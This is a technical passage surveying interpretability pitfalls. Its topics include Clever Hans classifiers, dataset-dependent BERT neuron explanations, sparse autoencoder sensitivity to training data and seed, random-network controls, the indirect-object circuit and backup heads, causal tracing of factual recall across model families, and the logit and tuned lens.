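In a well-known case, a classifier recognized horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs contained a copyright tag. The usual source is Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a public image-recognition contest that had collected its images automatically from Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers nor the participants noticed the tags for many years. Accuracy on the contest's own test images could not reveal the problem, because the tag was as useful there as in training.

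Explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer, revealed that the classifier was focusing on a tag in the image. A single test image can be enough to show this.

Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Pfungst showed in 1911 that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading cues from the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the same term for any model that relies on shortcuts in its training data instead of the relevant features.

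Pfungst's method of removing the suspected cue also works for the classifier. A researcher can erase the tag from a photograph of a horse, or paste it into a photograph of something else, and see whether the classification changes. Training on photographs without tags would not have taught a network this feature, so the finding applies only to models trained on this collection or on data with the same flaw.

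### One BERT neuron on several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) changed only the text they fed to the model. They ran the smaller BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took the last-layer vector of the classification token. They called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron and interpreted each neuron by reading the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

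The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and described the neuron wrongly.

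To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators judge whether each set of ten sentences had anything in common. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ten for some direction or a random sample. Besides single neurons, the researchers tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 coordinates.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
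|---|---|---|---|---|
| top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| random sample | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed more often about the top sentences than about the random samples, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is hardly any evidence that the neuron represents a particular concept. Across the four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

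Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The main one is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore come from different regions when the dataset changes.

This explains why the patterns differ between datasets, but not why there are patterns at all. The researchers explain the patterns by pointing out that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and the neuron is the first one. In the Quora data, questions about songs lie around $(5, 4)$, and all other questions have a first coordinate below 3. In the Wikipedia data, sentences about dated events lie around $(5, -4)$, and all others have a first coordinate below 3. The top sentences are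 all about songs in one dataset and all about dated events in the other, although a high first coordinate does not by itself indicate either topic.

To test this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each one to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 on average where annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 where they had not. The difference is in the expected direction, but both overlaps are small, so the test does not show that closeness explains most of the effect.

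A few unusual sentences also recur across the neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others account for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

The third reason is human error. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

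The study covers one model, BERT, and mainly its last layer, with an informal look at layers 2 and 7. But the explanation should apply to any model in which datasets occupy different regions of activation space and similar inputs have similar vectors.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its vectors vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

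Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict the next closing bracket, a model had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The researchers then replaced the second layer's queries and keys with simpler versions. One method kept only the main directions of variation, and another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. They computed both simplifications from 1,000 training strings.

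With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The two models also often disagreed on strings nested more deeply than in training. The original was about 75% accurate on these deeper strings, and it often succeeded at depths 11 and 12, where a version with eight directions failed.

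The researchers suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lose finer detail. A head that can only search for an open bracket at an odd depth can't distinguish depth 3 from depth 5. This does little harm in short strings with few candidate brackets, but it causes errors in longer and deeper ones.

A third simplification, which used no data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it out. It matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make a network look better at handling new inputs than it is, as well as worse.

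The researchers repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. The models showed no such gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. These models are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown.

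### How training text shapes a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. It became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For an internal vector $x$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j} z_j d_j.$$

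Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active the feature is, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros. The standard version is trained to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

so it has to reconstruct $x$ while keeping most features inactive. A newer version, TopK, keeps only the $k$ most active features.

An autoencoder's list of features has a fixed length, so a feature has to reduce the average error enough to be included. Suppose a feature for harmful requests would reduce the error by 1 wherever it is active. If it is active at one token in 100,000 in web text, it reduces the average error by 0.00001. If it is active at one token in 1,000 in chatbot conversations, it reduces the average error by 0.001, 100 times as much. An autoencoder trained on conversations is therefore much more likely to learn it.

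Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found this effect in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two sparse autoencoders for the same layer with identical settings, one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They then tested how well each one captured the refusal direction, which is linked to the model's refusals. This direction is the average vector at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones.

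It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did. The two most important positive features in the chat autoencoder were active at the end of harmful requests. The two most important in the Pile autoencoder were active at the end of the assistant's answers and at line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The two autoencoders scored similarly on the usual measure of quality. On conversations, the chat autoencoder explained 81% of the variation in the vectors and the Pile autoencoder explained 75%.

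Kissane and colleagues also trained two autoencoders on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one that used conversations as its training text captured the chat model's refusal direction better than the autoencoder trained on the chat model with text from the Pile. For this feature, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

The chat model has the same refusal direction whichever autoencoder researchers apply to it, so an autoencoder's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The study covers only one small model and the standard type of autoencoder, with a single training run per dataset, and training runs can differ a great deal.

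### Same model, same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the 160M Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

The order of the features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so the researchers first matched them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the vectors that detect the features (the rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$) and once for the directions $d_j$. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

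Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders trained with different seeds. The share was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight.

Features shared between seeds were easier to interpret on average, but some found with only one seed also had clear meanings. For example, one seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other seed was active on short fragments of words in non-English text.

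The amount of overlap between seeds depends on the autoencoder's type and size. Earlier work, which used smaller, standard autoencoders, had found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with standard autoencoders than with TopK, and less in larger autoencoders. Someone who had tested only small standard autoencoders on GPT-2 would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

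Shared seeds can also make agreement look more meaningful than it is. Another group matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on the shared seed.

They conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up a model's vectors rather than a complete list of its true features. Their results support this for TopK autoencoders, but less strongly for the standard type, which is more stable.

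### Random networks as a control

If a method finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing, its results on a trained network do not show what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies. They replaced all the weights in some copies with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and kept the trained embedding and output tables in others. They also used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step.

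A language model wrote a description of what activates each feature, and the feature's score measured how well that description picked out the tokens that activate it. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. In the smallest model, the randomized networks scored lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. Comparing with randomized networks is therefore most important for larger models, where the usual scores separate trained from random networks least well.

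Autoencoders may find features in random networks partly because the structure is already in the text. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change but $z$ does not, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers may add such structure, but they do not settle which effect is larger.

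In a further control, each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores then fell to about chance. This suggests that many features in random networks simply detect particular tokens.

A different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, did separate trained from random networks. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. The trained networks therefore had more abstract features, although the description scores did not show it. Heap and colleagues state that their results do not mean that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

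Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments, on Gemma 2 2B, compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One had fixed random feature directions, one had fixed random detecting vectors, and one could change its feature directions but had to keep their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or higher.

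The last kind explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders, and its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well as ordinary autoencoders on a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

But this restricted autoencoder could still learn a lot. If $w$ is a random starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it, the vector $0.8w + 0.6t$ has a similarity of 0.8 with $w$ and 0.6 with $t$. That 0.6 is a very strong alignment, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The autoencoders with fully fixed parts are a stricter control. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variation and did worse on the editing test,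 but they isolated a concept such as sentiment or language in a single feature almost as well as the ordinary ones (0.70 and 0.65, against 0.70). The case against the concept test is therefore stronger than the case against the reconstruction and editing tests.

The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This fits the refusal result, where the autoencoder trained on web text missed a feature that is rare in web text.

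### Checking a proposed feature

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. These should differ in more than topic. The bracket experiments showed a problem only when the strings had new structures or deeper nesting, so at least one dataset should make the task harder than in training. For autoencoders, researchers should also vary the training text and the seed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested Gemma 2 features for whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently across a range of datasets.

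The second check is to look at a feature's whole range of activation instead of only the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each. If the counts are 40, 31, 22, 15 and 9 from the lowest-activation group to the highest, the word becomes steadily less frequent as activation rises. Five different counts can be in $5! = 120$ orders, and only two of these steadily rise or fall, so a steady trend in either direction would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time.

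"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports a test of 915 common words with every neuron. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of word and neuron showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, though almost none would by chance. So some directions in BERT do have a consistent relation to particular words, though the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them. The words with the most such trends were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which people reading the top sentences would be unlikely to notice.

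The third check is to repeat the analysis on a random network. Heap and colleagues found that random copies with the same weight statistics as the trained model resembled it more closely than the untrained model did, so these copies are the harder test. The measure also has to suit the claim. If researchers claim that a feature is abstract, they should compare how abstract the features are in both networks, because a feature that detects a single word can have an equally high description score.

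A feature that also appears in the random network may still correctly describe the text, for example by marking every occurrence of a word. Such a feature applies to any network that receives this text, so it is not evidence of what this network learned in training.

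## Circuits and methods first worked out on GPT-2

A circuit is a set of model components that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers worked out several well-known circuits and methods on GPT-2 models before trying them on others. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in a sentence closely resembles circuits in Pythia, though the individual attention heads differ. The account of where GPT models recall facts seems to hold for most Llama models but possibly not for Qwen. The logit lens, which reads predictions off a model's middle layers, gave poor results on several other model families until researchers corrected it.

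### The indirect object circuit on one sentence

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple way to solve it is to list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small do this.

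They measured performance by the logit difference, the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To find the heads, they worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output with its value from the copy, but only along one path, such as the direct path to the output. A large fall in the logit difference meant the head sent useful information along that path.

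The circuit they found processes the sentence as follows.

1. At "went", previous-token heads copy in information about the token before it, the first "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because of the information copied there. Both kinds of head signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
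3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", pick up this signal, and add it to the queries of the next group of heads.
4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the earlier names. The signal steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The signal in step 3 contains both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. The evidence for step 4 is especially good. When Wang and colleagues computed what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident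 when it is wrong.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But they left all the feed-forward layers in place, and the model fails at the task without those after the first layer, so the circuit covers only attention's part of the computation. A smaller version without the backup heads (described below) and the negative name movers came even closer to the full model. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit contains the right kinds of heads, but it leaves out a good deal even for this one model and this one kind of sentence.

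### Unusual names and altered prompts

Averages over random names can hide consistent failures. One researcher ran GPT-2 small on all roughly 9 million sentences that the original templates can produce with the giver's name first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.3% of them, and it did so far more often for some pairs of names than for others. The average logit difference was 0.02 when Lisa gave something to Katie, which makes the two names about equally probable, compared with 1.8 when Lisa gave something to anyone else. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large chose the wrong name in only 0.04% and 0.06% of the sentences, with no obvious pattern. The failures with Lisa and Katie therefore seem to be a quirk of GPT-2 small, and the circuit does not explain them.

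The circuit does predict another kind of failure. If it works by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the model still did better than the three-step procedure predicts. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence, so that both names occur twice and the procedure has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above the other name on about 89% of their 200 prompts of this kind. They then tested the original circuit by itself and searched for a new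 circuit for each kind of prompt. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit should have failed, but it did better than the full model, and more than twice as well when Mary was named three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to replace everything outside it with averages. They called the effect S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject. The original sentences repeated only John's name, so the second "John" is the only repeated name with a path into the circuit's duplicate-token heads. The test therefore blocks the information that Mary is also repeated.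 The heads detect only John as a duplicate and steer the name movers away from John, so the answer is always right.

The full model works differently. Head 6 of layer 8, an S-inhibition head, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but at least twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit. Some other S-inhibition heads favour "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why the model still usually gets the answer right.

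When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for each additional mention of Mary. They started from the original circuit, which could have biased the search towards reusing it, but they also measured the effect of every other head in the model and found none that needed adding. The full model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. One cause seems to be head 2 of layer 2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first. This previous-token head also appeared in the work on position embeddings.

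Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its heads do, at least to prompts that differ from the originals by a sentence or two. But the three-step procedure does not accurately describe what the heads do on these prompts, where the model weighs two repeated names against each other instead of discarding both. The result also weakens a common kind of evidence, the high score of an isolated circuit, because a circuit can score well for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

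### The same task in Pythia

The tests above all used GPT-2 small. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in Pythia models and followed it through training. They used a faster method that estimates from gradients how much each connection matters, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They checked the main steps with path patching in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model does not learn the task.

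The Pythia models solve the task with much the same sequence of heads as GPT-2 small. S-inhibition heads, which depend on induction and duplicate-token heads, steer the name movers to attend to the right name. To measure how well this description fits, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected kind. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

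The individual heads were less stable. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance did not fall. A list of heads therefore describes one model at one point in one training run, though the kinds of heads and their order persist.

In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress a name lower the score of the correct one. Pythia has similar heads, which Tigges and colleagues call copy suppression heads, but they help by lowering the score of the repeated, wrong name. Unlike GPT-2 small's circuit, the one in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, though the larger Pythia models have them.

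This is fairly strong evidence that the mechanism is not a quirk of GPT-2 small, since Pythia's training recipe is so different. But Tigges and colleagues sorted heads into the categories already known from GPT-2, and they counted a head as a name mover if it scored only 10% on the relevant test, so some of the heads they grouped together may work somewhat differently. They also warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot solve, may allow more varied solutions. Wang and colleagues had already seen signs of variety in a first look at GPT-2 medium, where some heads that directly affect the output attend to neither name.

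Researchers still use GPT-2 small to study this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new results can be compared with the known circuit.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by removing all of them at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail, because other heads had started to copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four had behaved much like weaker name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had mostly followed the subject.

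"Interpretability in the Wild" suggested that dropout was responsible for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since a model trained with dropout benefits from having spare components that can take over when others fail. If this were the whole explanation, backup heads would occur only in models trained with dropout, and researchers could ignore them in models trained without it, such as Pythia.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and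 prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they read from the replaced layer.

This happened because later layers changed their output. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added much more to the right answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top prediction, also contributed by lowering it less once an attention layer had stopped raising it.

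Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer. If we remove it, a later attention layer adds 0.8 more than before, and a late feed-forward layer subtracts 0.6 less. The score then falls by only $2.0 - 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.6$, so the other layers have restored 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured about this share in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. In the early layers, most of the response came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the feed-forward layers.

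McGrath and colleagues found that a model can compensate without dropout, and they write that this disproves the dropout explanation. But dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2. The two effects may also have different causes, because McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers on factual prompts, while Wang and colleagues studied single heads on a name task. Even so, a behaviour that looked like a side effect of dropout also occurred in a much larger model trained without it, on a different task.

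Nobody knows why models trained without dropout compensate for removed layers, when no one removes layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes damages parts of the network, which would make backups useful.

Backup behaviour affects how researchers should read ablations in any model. If removing a component does little harm, the component may be unimportant, or other components may have taken over its work. Measuring the component's direct effect, or checking how later layers change after the removal, can help distinguish the two.

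### Causal tracing and factual recall

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "baseball". The method runs the model three times:

1. on the normal prompt, saving all the internal vectors;
2. with random noise added to the embeddings of "Honus Wagner", which usually makes the model lose the answer;
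3. with the same noise, but with one saved internal value put back, such as the output of one feed-forward layer at the last token of the name.

The indirect effect of that internal value is the probability of the right answer that it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{baseball}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{baseball}).$$

If the probability of "baseball" is 0.05 with the noise and 0.35 after the value is restored, the indirect effect is 0.30. Researchers average this effect over many facts and compare it across layers, token positions and the two parts of each layer.

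Meng and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They found large effects in the early feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject and concluded that these layers store facts about the subject. Other researchers then used this result to build methods for editing a single fact in a trained model, so it matters in practice whether the location is the same in other models.

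### Factual recall in seventeen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen models and four DeepSeek models. For each model, they picked 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of each fact's subject.

Restoration is the causal tracing described above. In the severing test, they restored an internal vector in the same way but kept the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at its corrupted value. If the recovery shrinks, the restored information must have travelled through that layer. In the knockout test, they set the attention or feed-forward outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the 50 tokens that the model then ranked highest were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

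Restoration recovered the most effect in the early feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, as Meng and colleagues had found, but in the early attention layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. The severing test gave a different result, and the table shows how much of the recovered effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layer where it was most concentrated.

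| Model | Where restoration pointed | Lost after severing attention | Lost after severing feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | feed-forward | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | feed-forward | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on feed-forward layers, and attention matters least in the two models that supposedly rely on it most. Choe and colleagues argue that severing a single attention layer fails as a test because information can still reach the answer through the others. They trust the knockout test more because it blocks five layers at once. In that test, blocking early attention did substantial damage in Qwen and the DeepSeek model.

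Their explanation fits the Hydra effect, in which one attention layer took over from another. But the two tests also measure different things, since restoration shows whether a layer's output is enough to bring the answer back, while severing shows whether the answer depends on that layer. An early attention layer in Qwen may carry enough information about the subject to restore the answer even if that information is also available elsewhere. The knockout test also sets outputs to zero, which removes any constant that later layers rely on along with information about the subject. In Llama 2, setting the massive activations to zero was disastrous, but replacing them with their averages did no harm. Repeating the knockout with average outputs would show whether the damage in Qwen comes from losing facts.

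The DeepSeek model in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own larger model, R1, a method called distillation, so it is not an independent case. Three of the four DeepSeek models are built on Qwen, which means eight of the seventeen models descend from Qwen. The fourth is built on Llama, and its recall looked like Llama's. The seventeen models are therefore weaker evidence than seventeen independent models would be, though the pattern does seem able to survive a good deal of further training.

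Results also vary within model families. Early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large too, and blocking it did clear damage in Llama 3.2 3B. The 7B DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues' main claim is that attention contributes more than feed-forward layers, but they describe the larger set of Qwen models only as using both.

Choe and colleagues looked for a cause and did not find one. Qwen might need attention to combine the several tokens of a long name, but the pattern remained when every subject was a single token. The width of the feed-forward layers does not explain it, since Llama 3.1 8B (14,336) and Qwen2.5 14B (13,824) have similar widths and different patterns. The number of heads, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary did not consistently predict the pattern either. Their abstract still attributes the difference to architecture,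 but the models also differ in their training data, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

Results agree across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and most of the Llama models. This is good evidence that early feed-forward layers matter for recall well beyond GPT-2, because these models have little in common apart from being transformers. For Qwen, the evidence supports a role for early attention alongside the feed-forward layers, but does not yet show that Qwen stores facts elsewhere. A researcher who wants to edit facts in a Qwen model should run these tests on it before relying on the GPT result.

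### The logit lens

A transformer normally turns a token's vector into a prediction only after the last layer. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying the same final step to the residual stream at earlier layers of GPT-2. This is the logit lens. If $x_l$ is a token's vector after layer $l$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the reading is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\,W_U\right).$$

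In GPT-2, readings from the middle layers are often sensible guesses at the next token, and later layers refine them. The model seems to form a rough prediction early and then improve it.

The method can work because every layer adds to the same stream. The final vector is $x_l$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the total that layer $k$ adds. Reading $x_l$ directly gives the prediction that the model would make if all the later layers added nothing. This is a good approximation if later layers make small corrections, and a poor one if they make large changes. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output, which probably helps, because its stream starts out in a form that the output matrix can read.

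Training does not require the middle layers to be readable, since the loss depends only on the prediction after the last layer. The logit lens gave poor results on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, on the multilingual model BLOOM and on some of the OPT models, where the middle layers often seemed to predict implausible tokens. These layers may still contain information about the prediction in a form that the output matrix cannot read, so a researcher could easily misinterpret the results as evidence that the models form their predictions only at the very end.

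For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates and, leaving out normalization, the final score of "cat" is the first coordinate and the final score of "dog" is the second. The vector at a middle layer is $(2, 1)$, so the logit lens gives "cat". If the later layers subtract 3 from the first coordinate on every text, the final vector is $(-1, 1)$ and the model predicts "dog". The middle layer already contained this answer, offset by a constant.

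Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that translate the middle layer's vector before the final step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\,W_U\right).$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible on ordinary text. In the example, $b_l = (-3, 0)$ turns $(2, 1)$ into $(-1, 1)$, and the lens correctly gives "dog". The matrix handles cases that a constant cannot. If a middle layer kept the evidence for "dog" in the first coordinate and the evidence for "cat" in the second, $A_l$ could swap the two coordinates.

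Massive activations should cause the same kind of problem. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they make the normalized vectors of different first tokens nearly identical, so the logit lens would give nearly the same reading for any first token. A tuned lens could avoid this by learning a matrix that ignores the extreme coordinates.

The tuned lens's correction makes its readings harder to interpret in one respect. The logit lens has no trained parts, so anything it reads is in a form that the model's output step can use. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, and it could do so using information in a middle layer that the model uses differently or ignores. A correct reading at layer 10 therefore shows that the information is available there, but not that the model has already settled on its answer. Belrose and colleagues check for this by finding the directions that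 most affect the lens's prediction and intervening on them in the model to see whether its output changes too.

McGrath and colleagues describe a further problem with any method that applies the output matrix to a single layer's output. In the Chinchilla model they studied, late feed-forward layers partly undo what earlier attention layers add to the top prediction. A layer that strongly promotes a word may therefore affect the final answer much less than its output alone would indicate, and only intervening in the model can show how much of its contribution remains.

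## Retraining with a different random seed

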